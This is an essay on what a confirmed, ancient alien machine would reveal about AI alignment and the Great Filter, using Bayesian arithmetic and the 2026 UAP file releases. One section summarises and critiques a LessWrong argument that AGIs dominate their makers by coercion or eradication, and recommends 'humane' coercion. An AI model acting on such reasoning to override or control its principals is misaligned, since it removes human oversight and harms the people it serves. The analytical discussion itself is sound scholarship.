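# What Confirmed Alien Machine Intelligence Would Tell Us About AI Alignment and the Great Filter

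## The question, its terms and what has been observed so far

Asking what a working alien machine would tell us about artificial intelligence (AI) is a thought experiment that involves two fields. Researchers who search for extraterrestrial technology want to know why they find no trace of other civilizations. Researchers in AI alignment want to know whether machines more capable than people will do what people meant them to do. Such a machine would give both groups evidence, but they would probably disagree about how to interpret it.

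The supposition runs as follows. Researchers find a machine of non-human origin that still works, and independent measurements confirm it. The machine is very old. It can do far more than it does, and in all that time it has not disturbed Earth. Its *makers* are the species or civilization that built it, or that built its ancestors. At some point they presumably went through an *AI transition*, the period in which a civilization builds machines more capable than itself. Nobody on Earth has a completed transition to study, so even one case from elsewhere would bear on whether intelligence and goals are independent of each other, whether advanced minds come to share values, and whether misaligned AI commonly ends civilizations or silences them. (How likely such a find is, and how people should respond to one, are separate matters.)

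### Confirmed, stable, restrained

The inference depends on all three of these words. One recent case falls well short of "confirmed" and helps show what the word has to mean. In June 2026 two federal agents reported a silent, matte-black triangle rising above a mountain ridge in the western United States, and the US government released the paperwork in October. According to International Business Times' *Pentagon UFO Files Detail FBI Agents' Report of Silent Black Triangle* (2026), the FBI recorded a sighting of about three seconds. The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon office that investigates such reports, recorded roughly ten seconds of ascent, twenty of hovering and two or three of departure. The two accounts differ by an hour on the time of the initial call, and the release contains no radar track, video or sound recording of the object.

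Footage from a single camera would not settle much either. Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist, leads a science council on the subject for the White House, according to Kluger's *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously* (2026). In International Business Times' *Harvard Astrophysicist Says Alien Technology Could Be Humanity's Biggest Discovery*, Loeb complains that nobody knows how far away the objects in the released videos are, so nobody can work out their speed or acceleration. One image from another direction would show whether the motion was unusual, but unusual motion would not establish that the object was an alien machine. The supposition needs separate evidence that the object is artificial, that no human built it, that it works and that it is old, all from groups that do not depend on each other's instruments. Video cannot supply the age, for instance, which would take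 something like a measurement of cosmic-ray damage to the object's surface.

"Stable" means that the machine has kept working, and behaving in the same way, for a very long time. A machine finished only eighty years ago might be slowly failing, drifting from its original goals, or building up before it expands, even if it seemed quiet when observed. A million quiet years would make all of these much less plausible. They would also suggest that whatever keeps the machine in check does not wear off quickly, which would be useful to know for anyone hoping to build lasting safeguards. They would not show that the makers survived, because the machine could have outlived them by most of that time or killed them.

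An agent shows *restraint* when it doesn't take resources or control that it appears able to take. A dead probe also leaves Earth alone, but observers learn nothing about values from its inaction. A case for restraint therefore has to include evidence that the machine could take, say, the Solar System's metal and sunlight. That evidence is hard to get, because a machine that rarely uses its capabilities gives observers few chances to measure them.

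### The silent sky and the Great Filter

Astronomers have found no confirmed sign of large-scale alien technology. This absence is the *silent sky*, also called the Great Silence or the Fermi paradox. A civilization that surrounded many stars with solar collectors, for example, would give off waste heat that telescopes could detect as excess mid-infrared light. The sky would still count as silent if we found one quiet machine near Earth, because the machine would not be *visible expansion*, meaning settlement or engineering on a scale that distant astronomers could detect.

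Smaller technology could easily have escaped notice so far. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) shows how little a failed search rules out. If a fraction η of planets has some feature, the chance that N planets all lack it is (1 − η)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of planets astronomers must examine without finding the feature before they can say with 95% confidence that the fraction is no higher than η. For a limit of 5%, that is about 60 planets. Suppose a survey of 60 planets finds no life, so that at most 5% of planets have it, and a second survey of the same planets finds no technology. At that limit only about three of the 60 would be inhabited, so technology could still be present on up to 64% of inhabited planets. The lack of detections so far is strong evidence against expansion across the galaxy, but it is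 much weaker evidence against civilizations that stay at home.

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson argued that since many planets could have given rise to an expanding civilization and apparently none did, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past. He used the term *Great Filter* for whatever makes it very improbable that dead matter on a given planet leads to a civilization that expands visibly through space. The filter can involve more than one obstacle, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that published counts of the hard steps tend to fall between four and six.

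People care about whether the filter is behind humanity or ahead of it. It is behind if the origin of life is the nearly impossible step, and ahead if technological civilizations nearly always destroy themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to Mars in 2008, writing, "I hope that our Mars probes discover nothing." Life that had started independently on a neighbouring planet would suggest that life starts easily, which would remove one candidate for a past filter and make a future one more likely. Haqq-Misra and colleagues explain that, on this reasoning, a discovery is worse news the closer the life is to humanity's stage of development. The reasoning doesn't apply neatly to an old machine, because its makers, or at least their technology, got beyond that stage.

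### Goals, means and values

An AI is *aligned* if it pursues what its makers intended and *misaligned* if it does not. Neither term describes how it treats other civilizations. Suppose a machine built to protect all life on its home world, including its makers, decided that the makers were the chief threat and removed them. It would be misaligned even if it never touched another planet. A machine that conquers other worlds would be aligned if its makers built it for conquest. Knowing that an alien machine had left Earth alone would therefore not be enough to call it aligned, because we would also need to know what its makers wanted.

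The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's claim that almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake, could in principle be paired with almost any degree of intelligence. For example, a machine able to rearrange planets could have the sole final goal of keeping an accurate count of the craters on one moon. The thesis does not cover how likely any such combination is.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The crater-counter and a machine that exists to compose music both need energy, spare parts and protection from anything that might switch them off. More energy helps each do its work better, even though energy is not its final goal. If nearly every goal gives a capable machine some reason to take more, it is surprising that a machine has taken almost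 nothing for a million years, and its restraint needs an explanation.

One candidate explanation is *value convergence*, the claim that sufficiently advanced minds come to hold similar final goals or norms, whatever their origin. Two civilizations that never met would both discover the prime numbers, and on this view something similar happens in ethics. A machine built by an ocean-dwelling species and one built by something like a termite colony would both arrive at, for example, a rule against interfering with weaker life. Value convergence can be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since minds might tend towards the same goals in practice even though other combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

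### How far one observation should move a belief

People could agree on every measurement of the machine and still disagree about how much to conclude from it. They can quantify that disagreement using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose that before the discovery, someone gives a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that advanced minds come to share values. Suppose also that the machine's restraint is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. The discovery has more than doubled this person's confidence, but they should still think the hypothesis is probably false.

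The ratio of 3 might come from a judgement that 90% of such machines would leave Earth alone if minds converge on values, and 30% would if they don't. A second person might put the latter figure at 85%, reasoning that Earth has little that an advanced machine needs. For that person the ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06, and the 10% rises to about 10.5%. The machine is just as astonishing as before, but it is close to uninformative because a ratio near 1 barely changes belief.

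Confirmation matters because a doubtful report should change belief much less. If a report has only one chance in ten of concerning a genuine machine, and a mistaken report has no bearing on the hypothesis, the first person's belief rises from 10% to only 11.5% (a tenth of 25% plus nine tenths of 10%). They also can't multiply in a separate ratio for each striking feature unless the features are independent of each other under each hypothesis. A factor of 3 for great age and another 3 for restraint would together bring the odds to even, but age and restraint may not be independent, since avoiding conflict may well help a machine last longer.

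Two biases can also distort the probabilities in the ratio. *Survivorship* bias arises when we can observe only those who survived a danger. Asking retired sailors how dangerous the sea is leaves out the sailors who drowned, and studying a million-year-old machine likewise leaves out any that failed in their first century. *Observer selection* arises because some histories leave nobody to observe them. If an alien machine had dismantled Earth a billion years ago, no human would exist to record it. Anyone able to ask whether Earth escaped will therefore find that it did, however rare such escapes are.

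### The evidence in late 2026

As of late 2026 nobody has confirmed an alien machine, though the US government has published many files on objects it cannot identify. On May 8, after an order from President Trump, the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) began to release files on UFOs, officially called unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Releases New Batch of Declassified UAP Files* put the total at 447 files after the sixth release, in September. A seventh followed in October, and CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026) reported another batch on November 20. The department's official page for the files, *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026), describes them as unresolved cases, in which the government cannot definitively determine what the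 observers saw. That description neither claims alien technology nor rules it out. AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, which came out in July 2026 according to DefenseScoop (2026), attributes all 370 cases that the office resolved in the period to prosaic objects such as balloons, birds, satellites and aircraft. It also reports no evidence that the government or any private body has ever captured or exploited UAP-derived material. However, its data stop at May 30, 2025, so it does not assess the 2026 releases, and AARO archived 191 of its 319 new reports for lack of data. AARO's director, Jon Kosloski, was more direct when he commented on the previous annual report, saying that the office had found "no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings, activity or technology," according to the 315th Airlift Wing's website. The closest equivalent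 for the 2026 files comes from a press report, De La Bahia's *El Pentágono divulga nuevos archivos sobre ovnis, sin pruebas de vida* (2026), which quotes one of the released documents to the effect that the US government knows of no evidence for extraterrestrial technology. Loeb, who thinks that a rare object might come from beyond Earth, saw "no clear evidence" of an alien-made one in the first release, according to International Business Times' *Harvard Physicist Avi Loeb Warns Pentagon UFO Files Could Expose Secret Enemy*.

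The machine therefore remains a supposition, and there are four main views of what it would show. Optimists would take it as a sign that at least one civilization got through the AI transition, and that people on Earth might too. Pessimists would answer that if technology this advanced has arisen elsewhere and we still detect no signals from other civilizations, something must stop civilizations from expanding, and humanity may not have faced it yet. Believers in value convergence would see the machine's restraint as a sign that advanced minds come to share values wherever they start. Sceptics would reply that one machine of unknown design and unknown makers is a poor guide to the AI that people build on Earth.

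## The hopeful reading: someone got through the AI transition

The optimists argue that if something has happened once, it must be possible. At present nobody can rule out that machines more capable than their makers wreck every civilization that builds them. The discovery would show that at least one AI transition left behind something orderly that still worked after a very long time.

This kind of argument comes from the search for radio signals. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that any message would most likely come from a society far ahead of ours, because one only slightly less advanced than us would have no radio astronomy. Its senders would have survived the dangerous period humanity is in now, which he called technological adolescence, and we would know this before decoding the message. Sagan was thinking of dangers such as nuclear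 arsenals and pollution, but the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky also had AI in mind. According to Physics Today's *SETI artificial intelligence and existential projection*, he warned that one of the crises facing a civilization "may well prove fatal" and gave the creation of artificial intelligent beings as an example.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made the same argument about alien machines in Vox. If UFO sightings really were evidence of alien probes, he wrote, that would be "an immensely hopeful sign", because at least one civilization would have gone far beyond humanity without meeting anything it could not survive. Hanson quotes the passage in Overcoming Bias' *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News* but disagrees with it, and his objection is the core of the pessimistic reading. Haqq-Misra and colleagues are closer to Matthews. They think finding many planets with large-scale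 technology would be a "genuine call for celebration", since many civilizations would then have learned to run an energy-hungry society without ruining their planet. A single machine, though, is much less than the widespread technology they have in mind.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies to AI a question from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. In the film, an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei wishes he had their answer, and he imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, with thinking machines as the last and hardest test. His optimism about humanity doesn't rest on evidence of aliens. An alien machine that never communicates would show that a civilization can pass the test, but it wouldn't answer the astronomer's question about how.

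The machine's age would show that advanced machines don't always break down or drift from their goals. The more important claim is that the AI transition isn't always fatal to those who go through it. Sagan had an easier case, because he could assume that whoever sent a message had survived. A machine may have outlived its makers, so optimists need some sign that the makers survived too. Such a sign would make the machine a counterexample to the belief that advanced AI always destroys its makers. Amodei describes a claim of roughly this kind, that the way developers train powerful AI will inevitably lead it to seize control. He rejects it because he thinks it rests on a loose argument about incentives rather than a proof.

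### How many civilizations tried

A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no civilization gets through the AI transition, but it's much less useful for estimating how often civilizations do, because of survivorship bias. Imagine meeting someone who has won a raffle. If you know that she was the only person who bought a ticket, her win suggests that the organizers were generous with prizes. If a thousand people bought tickets, somebody was probably going to win even if nearly all the tickets were worthless, and anyone who could show you a prize had to be a winner.

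Let p be the share of civilizations that get through the AI transition, and let N be the number that attempted it within reach, meaning close enough and early enough that a surviving machine of theirs could have turned up where people looked. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one survivor is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of N civilizations independently has probability p of getting through the AI transition, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With N = 1 this is just p. With N = 1,000 it is above 99.99% even if p is only 1%, and ten civilizations would get through on average. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) similarly notes that self-destruction in 99% of cases would do little to explain the silent sky, because the remaining 1% could still be numerous. So finding a survivor, however reassuring it felt,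 is what we should expect even in a universe where 99% of civilizations fail.

Sagan's own figures weaken his argument in this respect. He and his colleagues estimated that about a million civilizations in the Galaxy were capable of radio astronomy. If a million attempted the AI transition and only one in 100,000 got through, there would still be about ten survivors to find.

How far the discovery should move someone's estimate of p depends on what they believed beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. If someone considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior), their average estimate is 1/2. After a survivor is found, each value of p is weighted by the probability of at least one survivor given that value, and the average becomes (N + 3)/(2N + 4). For N = 1 this is 2/3, which is a substantial change. For N = 10 it is about 0.54, and for N = 1,000 it is 0.5005,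 which is almost no change.

Nobody knows N, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose the same person thinks N is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000. A survivor is about half as likely if N is 1 as if it is 1,000, so finding one moves the odds to about 2 to 1 in favor of 1,000. The find is therefore partly evidence that many civilizations tried, which leaves the average estimate of p at about 0.56.

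### Does it matter where the machine turns up?

An optimist might reply that N must be small if the machine turned up in one of the first places anyone looked. *Bayesian approach to SETI* (Grimaldi and Marcy, 2018) seems to support this. It models radio transmitters scattered through the Galaxy and calculates what a single detection would imply about the rest. In the model, k̄ is the average number of signals crossing Earth, and π is the chance that the survey could pick up a given signal, which depends on how much of the Galaxy the survey covers. The chance of at least one detectable signal is then 1 − e^(−πk̄), which is nearly the same as the formula above when successes are rare. If π is tiny and a signal turns up anyway, k̄ is probably large. Grimaldi and Marcy found that detecting one signal as powerful as the Arecibo telescope's radar, from within about 1,000 light years, would make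 it almost certain that more than about 100 comparable signals typically cross Earth.

So a nearby find would be strong evidence that survivors are numerous. However, the number of survivors is the number of attempts multiplied by p, and the calculation by Grimaldi and Marcy concerns only the product. A hundred survivors could be all of 100 civilizations or what is left of ten million.

A machine also differs from a radio signal because it can travel. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe covers 10,000 light years in a million years and could cross the Galaxy in about ten million. Finding an old machine in the Solar System therefore doesn't mean that its makers lived nearby, and N has to include every civilization that could have sent it. An older machine could have come from farther away, so more civilizations could have built it. It might even have come from another galaxy. Vinding's *Can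 we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* considers this possibility and gives a crude estimate of 20 trillion habitable planets within 300 million light years.

Grimaldi and Marcy also distinguish between knowing that there is *at least* one signal, which is all astronomers know early in a search, and knowing that there is *exactly* one, which they may learn from a complete search. Finding exactly one would be terrible news for the optimists. If the person with the uniform prior and N = 1,000 learned that only one of the thousand civilizations got through, their average estimate of p would fall from 50% to about 0.2%. A single detection is therefore more hopeful early in a search, when there may be more signals to find. In practice it would be hard to know that a search was complete, because quiet machines are easy to miss.

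### What one survivor refutes

The uniform prior is a poor description of what worried people believe. It puts a probability of only one in a million on p being below one in a million, so anyone who starts from it has all but ruled out near-certain doom. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, raise the same objection to using it to estimate how easily life begins. Life might need one particular long RNA molecule to assemble by chance, with odds worse than one in 10^50. A uniform prior all but rules this out, though the idea isn't crazy. They suggest also trying a log-uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that p is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in ten and 1.

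Under that prior, which runs from one in a million to 1, and with N = 1,000 again, there is a 50% chance before the discovery that p exceeds one in a thousand, because three of the six orders of magnitude lie above that point. The discovery raises that chance to about 89%. The lowest values of p lose the largest share of their probability. The chance that p is below one in 10,000 falls from a third to a little over 1%, because a thousand civilizations with such poor odds would probably have produced no survivors.

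The prior needs a lower limit above zero, and the choice of limit is arbitrary. Verendel and Häggström set theirs at one in 10^100. Someone who used the same limit here would begin with a 3% chance that p exceeds one in a thousand, and finding one survivor would raise that to about 89%. Optimists can fairly call this a large result. Someone who was nearly sure that the AI transition is hopeless would have to give up that belief, almost regardless of how hopeless they had thought it was.

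But they might not feel much safer. The average value of p under the original six-order prior rises from about 7% to about 13%, and there is still a 69% chance that fewer than one civilization in ten gets through. One survivor would refute near-certain doom, but it would hardly help decide between ordinary worry and ordinary confidence about humanity's chances. If one person thinks 10% of civilizations get through and another thinks 90% do, both should have expected at least one survivor among a thousand. The likelihood ratio between their views is so close to 1 that neither has a reason to change their estimate.

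### When several machines count as one case

How much we learn about p depends on how many AI transitions we find evidence of, not how many machines. If explorers found forty machines around forty stars, and all were copies of one original, there would still have been only one AI transition behind them, and we would learn no more about p than from a single machine.

We might also expect copying. Technology at the nearest star system need not have originated there, since one civilization might have seeded stars over a wide region. Finding it would therefore not be enough to show that civilizations are common around stars like the Sun, which is the inference that opens Centauri Dreams' *Alpha Centauri and the Search for Technosignatures* (2021). Centauri Dreams adds that a probe in the Solar System would suggest similar probes around other stars. We would also be far more likely to find a civilization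 that got through the AI transition and made a million probes than one that got through and stayed at home. The machines that are easiest to find in large numbers are therefore the most likely to share an origin.

Searches usually leave out the possibility that a single civilization built transmitters around many stars. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025), which used the Chinese radio telescope FAST, treats the observation of each star as an independent trial. This assumption is convenient while every search comes back empty, but it would mislead astronomers badly if they found transmitters at ten stars and one civilization had built them all. Haqq-Misra and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which life hardly ever begins but spreads easily between stars, so that all the technological planets in the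 Galaxy descend from one ancestor planet. They conclude that such a galaxy would give no extra confidence that humanity will spread in the same way, however many planets astronomers counted.

Hanson has suggested a subtler possibility than copies. Alien visitors might share life's origin with us through *panspermia*, the spread of life between planets. For instance, an impact might knock a rock carrying microbes off one planet, and the rock might later land on another. Life on the two planets could then evolve separately for billions of years. Vinding calls such relatives "panspermia siblings" and compares them to the other animals on Earth. Life may be very rare in the universe, but given that humans exist, it isn't surprising that chimpanzees do too, because we share an origin. Likewise, alien neighbours would be less surprising in an apparently empty universe if they were related to us.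 Vinding stresses that the idea is highly speculative.

Such a shared beginning would make the aliens and humanity a single case for judging how easily life starts. Its effect on the evidence about the AI transition is less clear. The aliens would have evolved minds, built machines and faced the danger separately from us, so theirs would be a second attempt. However, if ten sibling civilizations all got through, something in their common inheritance might have helped them, and civilizations from other beginnings might lack it. The ten would be weaker evidence about p in general than ten unrelated survivors, but they could be better evidence about humanity, since we would have the same inheritance. Hanson's suggestion therefore weakens the claim that civilizations usually survive, and it might slightly strengthen the claim that we will.

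Civilizations can also resemble each other without sharing an ancestor. Vinding mentions that the Milky Way might be unusually good for life, and that some of the organic molecules life needs may have formed in space and fallen on many planets. Researchers have found organic molecules in comets and cosmic dust. These influences would probably affect the chemistry of early life more than how a civilization handles AI billions of years later, but nobody can rule out some effect on both.

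Statisticians have a rough formula for partial dependence. If ρ is the correlation between any two cases, from 0 (their fates are unrelated) to 1 (they always share the same fate), then n cases carry about as much information about an average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred machines count as one if ρ = 1, about two if ρ = 0.5, and about nine if ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.5, adding another million machines barely changes the count.

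### The optimists' reply: independent lineages

Optimists can accept all of this and ask what would follow if the machines came from unrelated makers. Sagan took it as a lesson of evolution that organisms on other worlds must have followed pathways separate from ours, with different chemistry and very probably different kinds of society. If two such lineages both got through the AI transition, one lucky inheritance couldn't explain both successes.

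The table shows how belief changes as the number of independent survivors grows, using the log-uniform prior from one in a million to 1 and N = 1,000. Each number is a minimum because the search is assumed to be incomplete.

| What people have found | Average estimate of p | Chance that p exceeds 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7% | 33% |
| One survivor | 13% | 62% |
| Ten independent survivors | 21% | 97% |
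| A hundred independent survivors | 39% | nearly 100% |

If the hundred machines were copies of one original, the second row of the table would apply again. Independence therefore removes much of the objection, and ten unrelated survivors would make it very hard to argue that 99.9% of civilizations fail, since a thousand attempts would then produce only one survivor on average. But they wouldn't show that most civilizations succeed, because a 99% failure rate would produce ten survivors on average and so fit the find well. The table still gives a 97% chance that p exceeds 1 in 100, because nearly all the higher values would also produce at least ten survivors. The average estimate rises only to 21%.

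A smaller N would strengthen the optimists' case. If there had been at most 100 attempts within reach, ten independent survivors would raise the average estimate to about 38%. But it may be hard to find survivors that are independent and also come from a small N. Makers from distant galaxies are very unlikely to be related to us or to each other, but a region large enough to include them may also include an enormous number of failures. Makers from a few neighbouring stars would come from a much smaller pool, but they are also the most likely to share an origin through panspermia. The most encouraging find would probably be several machines whose makers lived close together but had incompatible biochemistry, such as different molecules doing what DNA does on Earth. It would then be hard to believe that the makers shared an ancestor, or that thousands of others nearby had tried and failed.

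## The pessimistic reading: something stops civilizations from expanding

Pessimists can agree with optimists that the detected machine intelligence survived. They worry about the absence of signs of other civilizations, which is harder to explain if technology has arisen at least twice.

Hanson (1998) notes in *The Great Filter* that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach. A few individuals of one species are enough to start filling a new niche, even if every other creature ignores it. Hanson expects the same in space. Most of our descendants may prefer to stay home, but over a million years some would probably leave, and their descendants would take over the matter and energy of one star system after another. Yet apparently none of the roughly billion trillion stars has produced an expansion that we can see.

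Hanson argues that two plausible stories cannot both be right. Biologists explain each past step, from the first cells to tool-using animals with big brains, and technological optimists explain how humanity will reach the stars. He also argues that the easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects are. He guesses that most of the difficulty lies in biology. He counts about nine hard biological steps and adds two more, getting the right kind of planet and surviving the near future. If the odds of passing each of the eleven steps were about one in a hundred, the combined odds would be one in 10^22, which roughly matches the number of stars. Even this fairly hopeful estimate gives humanity only a 1% chance of passing the last step, which Hanson says we would fail by permanently banning colonization as well as by destroying ourselves.

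*Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) considers what kind of danger could stop civilizations from expanding if the filter is still ahead. It would have to stop virtually every civilization, since a single expansionist one could fill the galaxy. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could colonize every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore poor candidates, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse like Rome's is also a poor candidate, because a delay of a thousand years hardly matters when some planets have had a head start of billions of years. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster. (Whether misaligned AI fits that description is a separate question.) The disaster need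 not kill everyone, and his list of dangers includes a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime.

### The arithmetic of an empty sky

Suppose that a billion planets are candidates, meaning that we would have noticed by now if a civilization from any of them had expanded visibly. Let a be the chance that one of these planets produces technology like ours, and b the chance that a civilization with such technology goes on to visible expansion. The expected number of visible expanders is a billion times a times b. Since we see none, that number is probably not much above one, so a × b is below about one in a billion. (The limit is rough because of luck. With one expander expected, the sky would still be empty about 37% of the time.)

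| Chance a of reaching technology | Technological civilizations expected | Limit on b, the chance of going on to visible expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 0.001 | none |
| 10^-8 | 10 | below 0.1 |
| 10^-3 | 1 million | below one in a million |

The last row is terrible news for a species that already has technology, while the first leaves its future open. We can't tell which row we are in from the silent sky alone. Bostrom points out that our own existence can't settle it either, because of observer selection. That bias doesn't apply to the machine's makers, so their existence would be evidence about *a*.

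Suppose someone who has already considered the silent sky gives 80% to the first row and 10% to each of the others. Then a machine from one of the billion planets turns up. If the first row is right, there was only about one chance in a thousand that any such makers existed. If either of the other rows is right, they almost certainly did. The first row therefore falls from 80% to under 1%, and the other two rise to about 50% each. A severe filter ahead of us, which this person had thought improbable, now seems about as likely as not.

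That calculation assumes that people would find a machine even if only one civilization had ever built any. Suppose instead that each civilization has one chance in a thousand of leaving a machine where people would look. Ten civilizations would give about a 1% chance of a find, and a million would make a find practically certain, so the figure in the last row rises to 99%. Hanson similarly thinks that radio signals would be worse news the closer their source. Optimists would welcome an easy find as a sign that many civilizations survive, but pessimists would ask why we can't see any of them.

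### How bad would each discovery be?

Haqq-Misra and colleagues work out what we could learn about the filter from surveys of distant planets, and roughly how many habitable planets astronomers would need to examine in each case. The table lists their results from most worrying to most welcome.

| What surveys find | What it would suggest | Planets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Life common, technology absent | The hardest step is close to us, just behind or just ahead | about 100 |
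| Life rare, technology absent | Earth is alone or among the first, and a filter may still lie ahead | about 3,000 |
| Life rare, but technology on most planets that have it | The origin of life was the hard step | about 300 |
| Life and technology both common | There is no filter, or it is in our past | about 50 |

The first row covers better and worse cases. If most inhabited planets had only a thin biosphere like early Earth's, we could hope that the hard step was developing complex life, which Earth has already done. If biospheres as vigorous as Earth's is today were common but technology was absent, the trouble would more likely come at about our own stage.

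Hanson and Bostrom would dispute the last row because, by their reasoning, common technology with no visible expansion is the worst result. The two sides disagree because Haqq-Misra and colleagues would count a galaxy full of comfortable civilizations that stay home as a success, while Hanson counts only expansion. He argues that even people who want humanity to stay put should worry if it won't live long enough, or be free enough, to have a one-in-a-million chance that some descendant leaves.

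A single machine fits none of these rows, because one case can't show whether technology is common. Unlike a planet survey, though, it does provide evidence about what happens to a civilization long after it reaches our stage.

### What a survivor leaves unexplained

At least one lineage would have left something that still works, so extinction could not explain why that lineage failed to expand. We can split b into s × v, where s is the chance that a technological civilization leaves a capable and lasting successor, whether a society or a machine, and v is the chance that such a successor expands visibly.

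Suppose there have been a million technological civilizations, so that b must be below one in a million. If s is one in a million, there is about one survivor, extinction explains nearly all of the silence, and v could be almost anything. If s is one in a thousand, there are about a thousand survivors, and v must be below one in a thousand. The more independent survivors people found, the harder it would be to explain the silence by extinction.

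The most reassuring explanation for a small v is that nobody can travel between stars. Civilizations would then have to stay at home, and humanity could still live a long time. Haqq-Misra and colleagues raise this possibility for a galaxy in which most inhabited planets have technology but none has spread. A machine that had reached the Solar System from another star would rule out that explanation.

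Other explanations depend on character. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman proposed that civilizations either destroy themselves or lose their territorial and aggressive habits, so that the survivors have no wish for an empire. Hanson replies that this would have to happen with very high reliability in one civilization after another, and that they give no reason to expect it. While a society still contains some variety, the members who want to expand will tend to outnumber the rest eventually. To prevent that, he thinks, someone would need control over reproduction, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas, which means at least a strong world government. (Believers in value convergence would add that advanced minds might all find good reasons to stay small.)

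### Does the silence imply domination?

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, puts an AI in the place of that government. It starts from the premise that either humanity is first or something general keeps civilizations like ours from leaving a large mark on the cosmos. According to the essay, humanity may well be early, but the claim that it is first is much harder to defend.

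The essay next argues that large-scale space industry needs enormous computing power for design, robotics, planning and coordination. A civilization with that much computing power will use it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work, before it builds anything visible from other stars, because AGI brings benefits sooner. People are very unlikely to limit their own expansion for long, so the essay concludes that AGI limits it for them. On this account, civilizations don't necessarily die out, but they stay small.

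An AGI could keep a civilization small by eradication, persuasion or coercion. Each would require what the essay calls a dominating AGI, one powerful enough to enforce an outcome on a whole civilization. The essay ranks persuasion as the least likely, because the AGI would have to convince everyone and keep them convinced, when it could more easily prevent anyone from leaving. It ranks eradication second, because that requires an AGI that chooses both to destroy its makers and to stay small itself, and fewer sets of values lead to both. It ranks coercion as the most likely, because coercion would follow from any view that open-ended expansion is dangerous, immoral or destabilizing.

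Much alignment research aims to build AI that helps people pursue their own ambitions without ruling them. The essay argues that if this reliably led to a good future, the sky would look different. Researchers who hope for a good future without domination should therefore face a heavy burden of proof. The essay suggests that a more realistic aim might be to make coercion more likely than eradication, and to make it as humane and predictable as possible.

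An old alien machine would strengthen the first step of this argument by showing that humanity wasn't the first to develop technology. At present, a critic can answer that technology may be so rare that humanity is the first to have it. The sky would then be silent whether or not helpful, non-dominating AI works, so the silence would not be evidence about AI.

It would do less for the later steps. In the discussion below the essay, one reader pointed out that we don't see large civilizations run by AIs either, so whether machines dominate their makers is a separate issue. A reply argued that without domination, the silence needs two explanations, one for the makers' restraint and one for the AI's, while if an AI with steady preferences is dominant, it needs only one. But a further comment noted that biological creatures are badly equipped for long journeys through space. The travellers would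 probably be machines or heavily re-engineered beings whether or not AIs dominate their makers, so explaining why machines stay at home might be enough.

A bigger gap is that domination would explain how an AI enforces its decision, but not why nearly every AI would decide against expansion. Suppose that a million civilizations each produce a dominating AGI and that 99% of these AGIs prefer not to expand. The other 10,000 would expand, and nobody in their home civilizations could stop them. The sky would stay silent only if no more than about one in a million wanted to expand, whereas instrumental convergence suggests that many would. According to the essay, coercion is the natural outcome if AGI converges on some objection to expansion, but the essay doesn't show that AGI would converge on one.

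The advice about alignment also depends on free civilizations choosing to expand. If an AI served its makers faithfully and they chose to live modestly, the sky would look just as empty to us. The essay's argument against this possibility rests mainly on human history, which is only one example.

### A ban on expansion

Hanson's later writing offers a version that needs much less agreement. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a civilization whose central government manages competition, overpopulation and changes in its members' values. Colonies around other stars could undo this. Messages would take years to arrive, so the government could hardly approve each distant decision, and if even one group of colonists began expanding permanently, the government would have failed even if it controlled all the others. The risk grows with the number of colonies, so the government may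 prefer to ban them. Hanson thinks humanity could face the same temptation within a few centuries.

He applies the idea to alien visitors in two posts from 2021 and 2023, collected in *Our Future*. He argues that the idea that some UFOs are alien isn't crazy, though he doesn't claim that any are. If some were, he thinks they would most likely come from a panspermia sibling of Earth whose government forbids expansion. It would allow expeditions to sibling stars, because another civilization might arise there and break the rule. The visitors would prefer persuasion to killing, so they would show us glimpses of impressive abilities and wait for us to adopt the rule. If we refused, they would control us more directly or exterminate us.

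This story requires only one government to maintain its ban on expansion, whereas the LessWrong essay's explanation requires nearly every AI in the universe to choose the same policy. Hanson supposes that life began on a rare kind of planet, perhaps one in a million galaxies, and that this planet seeded Earth and a few siblings. Other galaxies would therefore be empty, and the ban would explain why ours looks empty too. Most of the Great Filter would then be behind humanity, but the ban would still prevent us from expanding.

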